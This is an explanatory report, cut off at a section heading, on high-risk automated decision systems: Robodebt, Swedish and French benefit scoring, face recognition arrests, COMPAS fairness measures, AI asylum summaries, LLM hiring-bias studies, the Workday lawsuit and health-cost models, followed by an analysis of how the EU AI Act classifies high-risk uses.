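The government kept using income averaging even though tribunals repeatedly rejected it, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. In November 2019 it stopped raising debts based solely on averaging. The Federal Court found averaging unlawful the same year, according to SBS. In 2020 the government settled a class action and reduced every debt based on averaging to zero, according to the Royal Commission into the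 Robodebt Scheme. The commission's final report in 2023 called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as quoted in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million to settle a new claim by the victims.

Robodebt's computers applied the rule exactly as officials intended, so better software would not have helped. Automation made the harm much larger by letting the department apply a bad rule to hundreds of thousands of people. The case is therefore a good reason to scrutinise automated welfare decisions, though it is poor evidence about machine learning. It also shows that laws covering only AI can miss harmful systems. The EU AI Act probably would not apply to a system like Robodebt, since its recitals exclude software that only follows rules written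 by people. Canada's directive would apply, because it also covers systems that use fixed rules.

### Sweden's parental benefit model

In Sweden the model itself was a large part of the problem. The Swedish Social Insurance Agency used machine learning to score parents who claimed an allowance for staying home with a sick child. High scores led automatically to an investigation. The agency refused for three years to give Lighthouse Reports information about its models, but its supervisory body released data on 6,129 investigations from 2017. The model had selected 5,082 of these cases, and the agency had picked the other 1,047 at random.

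The random cases make this evidence unusually good. Investigators normally find mistakes only among the people they investigate, so an agency that mostly investigates women will mostly catch women. Because a random sample doesn't single out any group, it shows how often each group makes mistakes.

| Group, and whom it is compared with | Chance of selection by the model | Chance of a wrong flag for someone with no mistakes | Share of flags that were correct |
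|---|---|---|---|
| Women, compared with men | 1.5 times | 1.7 times | 0.93 times |
| Foreign background, compared with Swedish | 2.5 times | 2.4 times | 1.20 times |
| No degree, compared with a degree | 3.3 times | 3 times | 1.19 times |
| Below-median income, compared with above | 3 times | 3 times | 1.09 times |

The result for women is the hardest to defend. Women made no more mistakes than men in the random sample, but the model selected them more often, and its flags on them were slightly less reliable. For the other three groups, the agency could truthfully say that the flags were more reliable than average, even though honest people in those groups were far more likely to be investigated.

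These ratios do not measure how common the problem was. The agency investigated only about 6,000 of 977,730 applications, so even in the worst-affected groups an honest parent was unlikely to be flagged. The data also cover only one year, and the agency would not release its later tests.

The agency had designed its own fairness test, which was lenient. A group failed the first step only if its share of the flagged cases was double or half its share of the random sample, or differed from it by more than 30 percentage points. Lighthouse Reports calculated that a model could pass while selecting nearly four times as many women as men. People with higher education were the only group to fail this step, because the model selected so few of them. They passed the second step, so the model needed no correction by the agency's standard.

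The agency justified its secrecy by saying that fraud was widespread, but its estimate of fraud was doubtful. Case workers checked a random sample of applications but did not try to establish whether mistakes were deliberate. The agency then counted any application with two or more wrongly paid days as fraud. By that definition, nearly a quarter of the faulty applications were fraudulent. With a threshold of four days, the figure would have been just over 6%.

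The supervisory body had concluded in 2018 that the model did not treat people equally, but the agency rejected the finding. It also went ahead despite objections from its own data protection officer, according to Lighthouse Reports (2024). When the journalists presented their results, the agency did not dispute them. It argued that being wrongly selected was no disadvantage because a human investigator always made the final decision, but in doing so the agency ignored the burden of being investigated.

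Sweden's data protection authority opened an inquiry in June 2025. Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends 'discriminatory' AI model* reports that the agency withdrew the model during the inquiry, and that the authority closed the case that November because the risk had ended. The authority therefore never ruled on whether the model was unlawful. The agency said it had stopped using the model so it could assess whether the model complied with the EU AI Act. It had no plans to bring the model back because employers now send it data on absences, which it expects to be fairly accurate. The agency can use this data to check whether a parent was off work, so it has less need to guess who might be cheating.

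A similar dispute has reached France's highest administrative court. The family benefits agency, CNAF, published the source code of its scoring algorithm in January 2026. A coalition of campaign groups had already given the court an internal CNAF study from 2025 that acknowledged discriminatory effects, according to La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026).

### Face recognition and wrongful arrests

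Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 for stealing watches from a shop in 2018, a crime he had nothing to do with. They arrested him outside his home, in front of his wife and young daughters, and held him for about 30 hours. Police had run a blurry image from the shop's camera through face recognition software, which returned Williams's old driving licence photograph as a possible match. A security contractor who had not witnessed the theft then picked him out of a set of photographs.

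The software made the first mistake, but a possible match is only a lead. This kind of search returns the most similar faces in a database, and can do so even if the culprit's photograph isn't there. The photo line-up then added little independent evidence, because the software had already selected someone who looked like the thief, and anyone comparing the photographs with the video would tend to choose the same person.

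Detroit police repeated the mistake in 2023, when they arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking while she was eight months pregnant. In *Arrested by AI* (2025), The Washington Post counted at least eight wrongful arrests after face recognition matches in the United States. That number is probably too low, since police often don't disclose that they used the software. In a June 2024 settlement with Williams, Detroit paid him $300,000 and agreed that its police would not arrest anyone based solely on a face recognition match, or on a line-up that followed directly from one.

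Accuracy also differs between groups. In December 2025 the UK published tests by the National Physical Laboratory, its measurement institute, of the software that British police use to search custody photographs. At one setting, searches produced a false match for 0.04% of white people, 4.0% of Asian people and 5.5% of Black people. Among Black people, the rate was 0.4% for men and 9.9% for women. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, said it had bought a replacement that showed no statistically significant bias in testing.

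Police can reduce false matches by setting the software to require a closer resemblance. The Guardian and Liberty Investigates reported that British police chiefs did this after learning that the software was biased, but the share of searches that produced a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were losing leads, and the chiefs reversed the change even though they knew about the bias.

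These results apply to one algorithm at one setting, and newer algorithms can perform much better. But a more accurate algorithm would not stop police from treating a resemblance as proof.

### COMPAS and the conflict between fairness measures

COMPAS is an American tool that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend from a questionnaire and their criminal record. In *Machine Bias* (2016), the newsroom ProPublica checked the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, against whether police charged them with new crimes over the next two years. Among those who did not reoffend, the tool had rated 45% of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23% of white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 48% of white defendants as low risk, compared with 28% of Black defendants.

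Lighthouse Reports recounts that the developer, Northpointe, rejected ProPublica's way of measuring bias. Northpointe pointed out that Black and white defendants with a higher-risk rating reoffended at similar rates, about 63% and 59% respectively. Both sides' figures were correct, but they disagreed about which figures showed whether the tool was fair.

A score is calibrated if each rating, such as "high", goes with the same chance of reoffending in every group. Northpointe was defending a property close to this. ProPublica wanted false positive rates and false negative rates (the share of people who do reoffend but get a low score) to be equal across groups. In general, no score can meet both standards when one group reoffends more often than the other.

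Take two groups of 100 people. In both groups, 70% of people with a high score reoffend and 20% of people with a low score do, so the score is calibrated.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 50 | 30 |
| High scores | 60 (42 reoffend, 18 don't) | 20 (14 reoffend, 6 don't) |
| Low scores | 40 (8 reoffend, 32 don't) | 80 (16 reoffend, 64 don't) |
| False positive rate | 18 of 50 = 36% | 6 of 70 = 9% |
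| False negative rate | 8 of 50 = 16% | 16 of 30 = 53% |

People who will not reoffend are four times as likely to get a high score in group A as in group B. This is because group A has more reoffenders, so calibrated scores must rate more of its members high. Three in ten people with a high score will not reoffend, so more high scores mean more people wrongly rated high. Group A also has fewer people who will not reoffend, so those wrongly rated high make up a larger share of them.

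Now suppose that a designer sets both error rates at 20% in both groups. In group A, 40 of the 50 reoffenders and 10 of the other 50 people get a high score, so 80% of people with a high score reoffend. In group B, 24 of the 30 reoffenders and 14 of the other 70 people get a high score, so only 63% of people with a high score reoffend. A high score therefore means a lower risk of reoffending in group B, and a judge who treats all high scores alike would be too harsh on that group.

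The general relationship follows from the definitions:

f = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m)

Here f is the false positive rate, p is the share of the group that reoffends, v is the share of high scores that are correct, and m is the false negative rate. If v and m are the same for both groups but p differs, f must differ too, except in special cases such as a tool that never makes a mistake. Chouldechova used this equation in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), and Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a related result in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016).

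The result shows that some difference in error rates is unavoidable when base rates differ, but it is sometimes used to excuse differences it does not justify. In Sweden, women made no more mistakes than men, so differing base rates cannot explain why the model wrongly flagged women more often. More informative data can also reduce errors for every group, even if a gap between groups remains.

The base rates may be wrong too, because nobody can observe every crime and ProPublica and Northpointe both had to count new charges instead. If police charge Black people more often than white people for the same behaviour, a score could be perfectly calibrated to charges and still overstate how dangerous Black defendants are. Adjusting the formula alone would not fix this, because the fault would lie in policing.

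Mathematics cannot settle which measure should take priority. Equal false positive rates seem more important when a high score leads to detention, because false positives are then people detained who would not have reoffended. Calibration matters more if the score is used to offer scarce drug treatment to those most likely to need it. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges continue to consider COMPAS scores at sentencing, provided the score did not determine the sentence and came with written warnings about its limits. Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, has since changed its name to Equivant.

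### Britain's visa traffic lights

From 2015 the Home Office used a "streaming tool" to rate every entry visa application red, amber or green, according to SCL's *Home Office to change visa streaming algorithm*. Nationality was one of the factors it used. Foxglove, a campaign group that helped to bring a legal challenge, says in *Home Office says it will abandon its racist visa algorithm* that applicants from a secret list of nationalities automatically received a red rating and were likely to be refused.

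The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants argued that this was direct race discrimination. It also argued that the process was irrational because it created a feedback loop, as its lawyers explain in Monckton Chambers' *Nikolaus Grubeck and Ciar McAndrew act for JCWI in successful challenge* (2020). Officials were more likely to refuse applicants from nationalities on the list, and the Home Office used the high refusal rate to justify keeping those nationalities on it. The rating could also influence how an official viewed an application.

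Before a judge could hear the case, the Home Office's lawyers wrote on 3 August 2020 that the department would stop using the tool "pending a redesign of the process", according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration "Streaming Tool" before Judicial Review* (2020). The suspension took effect four days later. Euronews' *UK to stop using racist visa algorithm after legal challenge* (2020) reported that the department said it did not accept the allegations. No court has ruled on whether the tool was discriminatory, and there is no public count of the people it wrongly disadvantaged. The campaigners say officials introduced the bias themselves by putting nationalities on a list.

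### Lie detection at the EU's borders

The EU spent €4.5 million on iBorderCtrl, a research project in which computer-generated border guards questioned travellers while software looked for signs of lying. The trial ended in 2019, according to The Star's *EU's lie-detecting virtual border guards face court scrutiny* (2021). Patrick Breyer, then a German member of the European Parliament, sued to obtain documents about the project's legality and reliability.

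He won only partial access. In December 2021 the EU's General Court ruled that the public could see general discussion of this kind of technology. But information about iBorderCtrl itself, including its false positives and the risk of discrimination, could stay secret to protect the companies' commercial interests, according to Patrick Breyer's *iBorderCtrl*. Judges dismissed his appeal in 2023, as Biometric Update's *EU court rules research can be trade secret* reports.

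ARTICLE 19's *EU* notes that Breyer also questioned whether software can detect lies from a person's appearance at all. If the method doesn't work, more training data will not fix it. An honest traveller may look nervous because they are tired, or because a machine is testing them for lies.

iBorderCtrl was a pilot, and there is no public evidence that it caused anyone to be turned away. The case is mainly a warning about secrecy. The public paid for the research and still cannot find out how often the system accused honest people.

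### AI summaries of asylum interviews

The UK now uses AI in asylum casework nationwide. One tool uses a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to summarise interview transcripts, which can run to 50 pages or more. A second searches the government's information about conditions in applicants' home countries and summarises what it finds. Neither scores applicants or recommends a decision.

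The Home Office tested the summary tool in 2024. According to its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), officials who used the tool reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster on average than a comparison group, a saving of 32%. Reviewers who checked a sample of decisions found similar quality in both groups.

That second result is weaker than it sounds because specialists read every summary before officials saw it and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete. The trial therefore could not show what happens when an official relies on a bad summary. It was also small, with 334 logged cases in the test group and 95 in the comparison group, where officials had no summaries. The Home Office acknowledged that it could not fully test for differences between groups of applicants.

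The Home Office put the tool into general use in late April 2026 without checking every summary. Its specialists sampled 203 summaries between April and July, and 22% failed a first assessment. They reassessed 56, and 30 of those, or 15% of the full sample, failed a second time, according to the Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*. The campaign group Open Rights Group estimates that the Home Office handled about 70,000 cases in that period. If each case had a summary and the sample was representative, more than 10,000 summaries would have been unfit for use, but the Home Office has confirmed neither assumption.

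The new failure rates are not directly comparable with the 9% in the trial because the standards differ. A summary now fails if specialists consider it unhelpful for understanding the case, or if it scores badly for factual consistency. They also score whether it left out the most important facts, but a poor score for that alone does not make it fail (Illingworth, 2026, *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*). This is a serious gap, because if a woman says that police detained her twice and the summary mentions only one detention, every sentence in it may be true and her claim will still look weaker.

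Ministers' main answer is that officials must read all the evidence before they decide, as the immigration minister Alex Norris told Parliament (Parallel Parliament, *Asylum*, 2026). Illingworth replies that the 23 minutes were saved on reviewing transcripts, so the tool saves time only to the extent that the summary replaces the transcript. That slightly overstates the case, because an official who read the transcript last week might use the summary as a reminder, as some officials in the trial described doing. But the trial did not measure how much of each transcript officials read, so the ministers' assurance is also untested.

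Applicants cannot easily catch mistakes. The Home Office does not tell them when it has used AI on their case, according to Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published in October 2026. The summaries in the trial didn't show where in the transcript each fact came from, which also makes errors harder for officials to trace. There are no plans for an independent audit. Norris said in April that specialists were still testing the policy search tool, but his successor confirmed in August that the testing had stopped.

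Open Rights Group wants the Home Office to suspend both tools. It points out that since April 2026 the department has made about 42% fewer initial decisions a month than a year earlier. That casts doubt on claims of greater efficiency, but staffing or policy could also explain the fall. Nobody has yet shown that a faulty summary led to a wrongful refusal. Such a case would be hard to find, because claimants are unaware of the summaries and specialists check about 0.3% of them.

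## Why are employment and health care on the same lists?

The main argument for putting employment and health software on the same lists as police software is that employers, insurers and hospitals decide who earns a living and who gets treatment, and the people they turn down often can't find out why. The lists treat the two fields differently. The EU gives employment its own area, but covers health tools through medical-device law and through entries on public services, insurance and emergency care.

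### Private decisions and public ones

The welfare recipients in *Goldberg v. Kelly* could demand a hearing because the US Constitution's guarantee of due process binds the government, but that guarantee does not cover hiring by private employers such as supermarkets. A rejected job applicant typically gets a form email with no reasons and no appeal, and so has less chance of correcting a mistake than a claimant whose benefits an agency has stopped. But a single rejection rarely deprives anyone of their livelihood, because there are other employers.

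That answer assumes the other employers will judge the applicant differently. Suppose someone applies for 20 jobs and has a 10% chance of getting past the first screening for each. If the 20 employers screen independently, the chance of getting past at least one is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. If all 20 use one tool that always gives this person the same result, the chance is still 10%.

Some vendors are large enough for this to matter. Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports on job applicants who are suing Workday, an American maker of human-resources software. Citing a Workday witness, the applicants say that more than 356 million applications went through the company's recruiting platform in 2024 and that employers made more than 27 million job offers through it. Real hiring probably falls between the two extremes,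 since Workday's software compares applicants with each job separately and employers choose which AI features to turn on. Most employers may not turn them on. According to Workday's court filings, 112 of the roughly 600 employers mentioned in the applicants' sworn statements had enabled one of the disputed features.

Competition also protects patients less than it protects job applicants. An employer whose software rejects good candidates loses good workers, so it has some reason to fix the software, though not much if it has 300 other applicants. A health insurer that wrongly refuses to pay for treatment saves money unless the patient appeals.

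Private ownership alone is a poor reason to exempt a system. Governments often hire companies to do their work, and the European Commission notes that the EU list's entries for public authorities also cover private firms acting on their behalf. Otherwise an agency could escape the rules by outsourcing a task, even though the risk to people's rights would be the same.

### How a hiring tool ranks applicants

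Workday's Candidate Skills Match is a fairly typical example. The software extracts skills from the employer's job posting and from the applicant's CV and application, compares the two sets, and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low", or as pending or impossible to score. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) takes this description from Workday's answers in the lawsuit. A recruiter with hundreds of applications may read only the strong matches and so reject everyone else on the grade alone.

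A hiring model trained on data about a company's existing staff may favour people who resemble them, and one trained on recruiters' choices can reproduce the recruiters' prejudices. The applicants allege that Workday's products do both, which Workday disputes.

Removing race, age and health from the data does not solve the problem, because other details can stand in for them. Derek Mobley, who brought the case, listed Morehouse College, a historically Black college, on his CV. A graduation year suggests someone's age. Another plaintiff, a cancer survivor with asthma, argues that employment gaps and medical leave can reveal an illness. Workday replied in a statement to HR Dive (2026) that its tools "are not trained to use — or even identify — protected characteristics", but that could be true of a tool that still marks people down for career gaps.

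The same small penalty does more damage when competition is stiff. Suppose two equally qualified groups would have the same bell curve of scores, but the tool takes a fifth of a standard deviation off everyone in the second group. If the cut-off lets through half of the first group, it lets through 42% of the second, a rate 16% lower. If it lets through only the top 5% of the first group, it lets through about 3.3% of the second, a rate 35% lower.

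### Experiments on language models that screen CVs

Employers can also ask a general-purpose language model to judge CVs. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 such models with a method that economists have long used on human recruiters. The study created four pairs of fictitious candidates for each of about 6,000 real American advertisements for entry-level jobs. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. Each model assessed 24,024 pairs, answering "yes" or "no" to whether each candidate should get a phone interview.

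| | Names by race | Names by gender |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023 | Favoured white names by 2.12 percentage points | Favoured men by 1.92 points |
| Later models with a significant gap | Nine of 13 favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points | Ten of 12 favoured women, by 0.18 to 5.80 points |
| Later models with no clear gap | Four | Two |

GPT-3.5-turbo gave both candidates the same answer in 94% of pairs. In the rest, it chose the white name 953 times and the Black name 443 times. In a field experiment with about 83,000 applications to 108 large American companies, human recruiters favoured white names by 1.6 percentage points. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026 and one of the newest models in the test, showed no clear gap by race or gender.

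So the assumption that a language model will prefer white men is out of date, but a gap in favour of Black applicants or women is also discrimination. The evidence for a reversal over time is weaker than the number of pairs suggests, because only one model represents the earlier period. Two of the nine gaps in favour of Black names are also no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of models tested. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to remove bias overcorrected and then improved. That explanation fits the results, but the experiment didn't test it.

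Other studies have had mixed results. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) cites a test by Rozado of 22 models on 70 professions, in which nearly all the models preferred women. It also cites Sivakaminathan and Musi, who found that ChatGPT reproduced the gendered language of job advertisements when it assessed candidates. The wording of an advertisement may therefore affect which gender a model prefers. An older study by Veldanda and colleagues found no detectable bias by race or gender, but Gao and colleagues point out that its CVs also differed in education and experience, which makes an effect of race hard to isolate.

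Specialised products may behave differently from chatbots. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025), by researchers at the hiring-software company Eightfold, compared the company's product with general language models on about 10,000 real pairs of candidates and jobs. It used the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group, so 1 means equal rates. The lowest ratio for any racial group was 0.957 with Eightfold's product and 0.809 with the best of the language models. American regulators have traditionally treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. Eightfold had an obvious interest in this result. Impact ratios also don't separate bias from real differences in qualifications, as the tests with paired names do.

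None of these experiments shows how a recruiter would use the answers. Gao and colleagues also asked about one candidate at a time, so every candidate could get a yes, whereas an employer can offer only a limited number of interviews. They kept age the same within each pair, so their results don't measure age discrimination, the claim that has drawn the most people into the case against Workday.

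### *Mobley v. Workday*

Mobley is a Black man over 40 with a disability. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening tools and that all of them rejected him, sometimes within hours. He sued Workday, not the employers, in February 2023.

His main legal theory is disparate impact, under which a practice can be unlawful if it disadvantages a protected group without good reason, even if nobody intended it to. The judge, Rita Lin, rejected the claim that Workday had discriminated deliberately, but in July 2024 she let the rest of the case continue on the basis that Workday may have acted as the employers' agent. Strydom (2026), in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings*, explains the distinction Lin drew. The maker of a spreadsheet isn't responsible if an employer uses it to filter out everyone over 40, because the spreadsheet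 takes no part in the choice, whereas Workday's tools allegedly do, by recommending some candidates and rejecting others.

In May 2025 Judge Lin allowed the age claim against Workday to proceed as a collective action, which other applicants aged 40 and over can join. Workday had objected that the group might include hundreds of millions of people. Lin replied that "allegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice". She also rejected Workday's argument that it doesn't recommend anyone, because its own website advertised AI-driven job recommendations. The decision was preliminary, and the applicants needed only plausible allegations, not proof.

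Since then, the applicants have won most of the legal arguments. In March 2026 Lin held that they could bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law, although two federal appeals courts elsewhere have held that this part of the law protects only existing employees. In June she also let claims under California law go ahead. Under that law a vendor is directly responsible for what it does on an employer's behalf, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*.

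The applicants have had less success getting evidence. In May 2026 a magistrate judge ruled that Workday could keep the results of its bias tests secret, because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. Workday had mentioned the tests in a public fact sheet, but the judge held that this did not require it to disclose the results, according to *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*. She also ruled that Workday did not have to hand over applicants' data, which belongs to the employers, but some employers had told the applicants to get the data from Workday.

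The applicants asked in September 2026 to turn the remaining claims into a class action, which would cover everyone affected unless they opted out. Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises Workday's arguments. The company says there is "no evidence" that its AI scored the overwhelming majority of those people. It also says the applicants' expert did not analyse age, because the data the applicants obtained doesn't include it. Finally, it argues that people report the same rejections and silence from employers that had the AI features switched off.

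The last point carries little weight. People join a lawsuit like this because employers have rejected them, so their accounts would look much the same whether or not the AI was biased, and cannot prove the applicants' case either. A comparison of scores and outcomes by age across many employers would help, but nobody has put one before the court. Lin will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. She has not ruled on whether the tools discriminate.

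### A health model that predicted cost instead of need

In the best-known case in health care, American hospitals and insurers used a model to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complicated illnesses. Its developers used each patient's medical costs over the following year as the measure of how much help the patient would need, and the model predicted those costs well.

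Obermeyer, Powers, Vogeli and Mullainathan examined the model in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large hospital system. The model did not use race, and it predicted costs about equally well for both groups. But Black patients cost around $1,800 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, partly because they had less access to care. The model therefore gave them lower scores than equally sick white patients. At the score that triggered automatic selection for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Selecting equally sick patients at the same rate would have raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

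The model measured the wrong thing, which its developers could largely fix, whereas the COMPAS dispute was a conflict between two reasonable measures of fairness. When the researchers worked with the developers on a version that predicted health as well as cost, the excess illness among Black patients compared with white patients with the same score fell by 84%. A patient who didn't get a call from the programme would not have known that there was a score, and the researchers found the problem only because they had the model's inputs and scores alongside patients' later health.

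More recently, Omar, Soffer, Agbareia and colleagues, in *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models* (2025), gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, half of them real. Each case had 32 versions that differed only in how they described the patient, for example as Black, homeless or rich. The models recommended CT and MRI scans more often for patients described as high-income, even though the symptoms were identical. They also recommended mental health assessments for some groups of gay, bisexual and transgender patients six to seven times as often as doctors considered appropriate, so extra attention is not always a benefit. The researchers wrote these labels into the cases and no hospital acted on the answers, so the study shows what mistakes the models can make, but not how often patients are harmed.

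The stakes are clearest in insurance, though the public evidence there is the weakest. A tool called nH Predict compares patients with past patients to estimate how long they will need nursing home care after leaving hospital. Families sued the insurer UnitedHealth in 2023, alleging that it used these estimates to stop paying while patients still needed care, and that patients who appealed won over 90% of the time. UnitedHealth says the tool is a guide and does not decide coverage. In February 2025 a federal judge let the claims for breach of contract and bad faith continue but dismissed the others, mainly because federal Medicare law overrides them.

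A US Senate subcommittee reported in 2024 that UnitedHealthcare's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022, while the company was automating more of the process. Automation may have caused the rise, but a change of policy could have too. Across the private Medicare market as a whole, insurers refused 3.2 million requests for advance approval in 2023, according to KFF, a health policy research organisation. Patients or their doctors appealed only 11.7% of these refusals, and insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7% of the refusals that were appealed. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so that reversal rate cannot be applied to all refusals. Still, about 2.8 million refusals went unchallenged. The figures do not separate refusals that involved an algorithm from those that did not.

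### Is existing law enough?

Critics of extra AI rules for work and health argue that both fields already have plenty of law. American employers may not discriminate by race, sex, age or disability, whatever tool they use, and in a disparate-impact case their motives are irrelevant. They must also keep records of job applications, and a court may hold missing data against them, as CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) warns. Other countries have similar laws. In New Zealand, as Strydom notes, an employer must show a good reason for a neutral-looking practice that disadvantages a protected group. Manufacturers of riskier medical devices need a regulator's approval before selling them.

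*Mobley* supports this argument up to a point. Lin applied decades-old statutes to an AI vendor and needed no AI law to do so. Additional duties could cost employers money without protecting anyone new, and might encourage some to return to human recruiters, who also discriminate.

The usual reply is that these laws mostly work after the harm, and depend on evidence that the injured person does not have. *Mobley* supports this reply even more strongly. The case will be four years old by the next hearing, and the parties will still be arguing about who can take part. The employers have the applicants' data, the vendor's lawyers have the bias tests, and the applicants have rejection emails. Lawyers now advise companies to run such tests through their legal departments so that the results stay confidential.

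Public enforcement could fill part of this gap, but it has weakened in the US. In April 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, to stop using disparate impact, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. The Commission's guidance on testing hiring algorithms for disparate impact has also disappeared. Individuals can still sue, but they lack an agency's powers to investigate.

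Requiring employers or vendors to test a tool before use and report the results, as New York City does for some hiring tools, addresses this problem directly. It could also help later claimants find out more. A magistrate judge let Workday keep its tests confidential partly because the company had never submitted the data to a regulator. A vendor required to submit its data would find it harder to argue for confidentiality on that ground.

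The reply is much weaker for medical devices, because device law already applies before a product reaches patients. For a scanner that looks for tumours, a separate AI law may add little except paperwork. But device law doesn't cover everything that affects treatment. In 2016 the US Congress excluded administrative software from the definition of a medical device. The exclusion covers software that predicts future use of care from past insurance claims or determines eligibility for health benefits. The model Obermeyer's team studied fits that description, and many insurers' coverage tools probably do too. Since 2024, Medicare has required its private insurers to consider each patient's circumstances when deciding coverage and has barred them from relying on an algorithm alone. But a patient who suspects that an insurer has broken this rule still has to find out whether it used an algorithm.

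## How does the EU AI Act decide that a use is high-risk?

Whether a system is high-risk under the EU AI Act depends mainly on what its provider says it is for. If that purpose matches one of the uses in Annex III, the system is high-risk, unless it performs only a minor task and does not profile anyone. A separate rule, based on product safety law, covers medical devices and other regulated products. Providers classify their own systems before selling them or putting them into service.

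For the uses in Annex III, a provider works through four questions:

1. Does the system's intended purpose match a use case on the list?
2. If the entry covers only public authorities, will a public authority use the system, or somebody acting on its behalf?
3. Does the system meet one of the four conditions for exemption in Article 6(3)?
4. Does it profile people? If so, the exemption is unavailable and the system is high-risk.

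Software like Robodebt's, which only follows rules written by people, probably never reaches the first question.

The European Commission was supposed to publish guidelines on these questions by 2 February 2026. It released a draft on 19 May and consulted on it over the summer, but does not appear to have adopted a final version by early December. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, and the Commission acknowledges that only the Court of Justice of the EU can settle what the Act means. The Commission's examples are therefore a good guide to how regulators will probably read the law, but a court could disagree with any of them.

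### Intended purpose

The intended purpose is the use that the provider describes in its instructions, sales materials, public statements and technical documentation. Suppose a company's contract calls its product a general document tool and excludes high-risk uses, but its sales staff show immigration offices how to rank asylum claims with it. The exclusion would not help the company, because the European Commission looks at how a provider presents its product overall.

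This matters most for general-purpose systems such as chatbots, which can do many of the listed tasks even though nobody designed them to. If a provider presents a chatbot as suitable for all kinds of work and does not consistently rule out the listed uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of its purpose, especially where they are feasible and foreseeable. Almost any capable chatbot can rank CVs, so on this reading its provider must either clearly exclude such uses in all its materials or meet the high-risk requirements.

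A customer can also make a system high-risk by changing its purpose. Suppose a city buys a chatbot whose provider has clearly ruled out high-risk uses, and sets it up to assess housing claims anyway. The city then takes on the duties of a high-risk system's provider. Article 25, as amended in July by the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), normally requires the original company to share technical documentation and known limitations with the new provider. But it exempts a company that clearly specified that its system was not to be turned into a high-risk one, so the city would have to meet the requirements without any right under that article to the information it needs.

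### Public authorities and those who act for them

The entries for benefits, policing and migration apply only to systems used by or on behalf of a public authority. The entry for courts has a similar limit, though it also covers alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration. The entries for employment, credit and insurance apply regardless of who uses the system.

A private firm acts on behalf of an authority if the authority has delegated a task to it or asked for its help in a particular case. A firm that acts on its own account is not acting on behalf of an authority, even if the law requires it to act. The European Commission gives the example of an accounting firm that uses AI to detect money laundering because financial law obliges it to. The policing entry does not cover that firm's software, even though the police may well receive the results.

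Because of this limit, the Act can treat uses differently even when they look the same to the person affected. The benefits entry covers a council that uses AI to decide which homeless people get a bed, and a charity that does so while running the council's shelter on its behalf. It probably does not cover a charity that uses AI, on its own initiative, to allocate beds in its own shelter.

### The Article 6(3) filter

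Some systems match a listed use but contribute very little to the decision. Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt such a system if it meets any one of four conditions.

- The system performs a narrow procedural task. Sorting the documents in a visa file into fixed folders qualifies, but labelling them "useful" or "less useful" does not.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed. A writing assistant may polish a manager's finished report on a promotion, as long as it leaves the rating and the recommendation alone.
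- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them. A tool may point out that an official's completed decision differs from earlier ones, so that someone can review it properly, but it may not work out a new decision itself.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment. Finding the legal provisions that apply to benefit claims qualifies, whereas recommending what to do about a particular claim does not.

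The Commission wants providers to interpret these conditions narrowly, but it does not add a separate test of how risky the system is. So a provider whose fraud model rarely makes mistakes cannot use its test results to leave the high-risk tier, and a system that meets a condition is exempt even if some risk remains. The probability of harm therefore matters less to the filter than Gasiola and colleagues suggest, because a provider has to show that the task is minor, not that harm is unlikely.

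This approach is hard to apply to summaries. The European Commission exempts tools that summarise medical reports for officials who decide on health benefits, and tools that neutrally summarise asylum interviews. If an EU country used a tool like Britain's asylum summariser, the tool's provider could probably claim the exemption, even though specialists found some of the British summaries inaccurate or incomplete. The Commission withholds the exemption from a tool that adds details the applicant never gave. It does not mention omissions in its example, although leaving out an applicant's detention could damage an asylum claim as badly as inventing one.

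### The profiling exception

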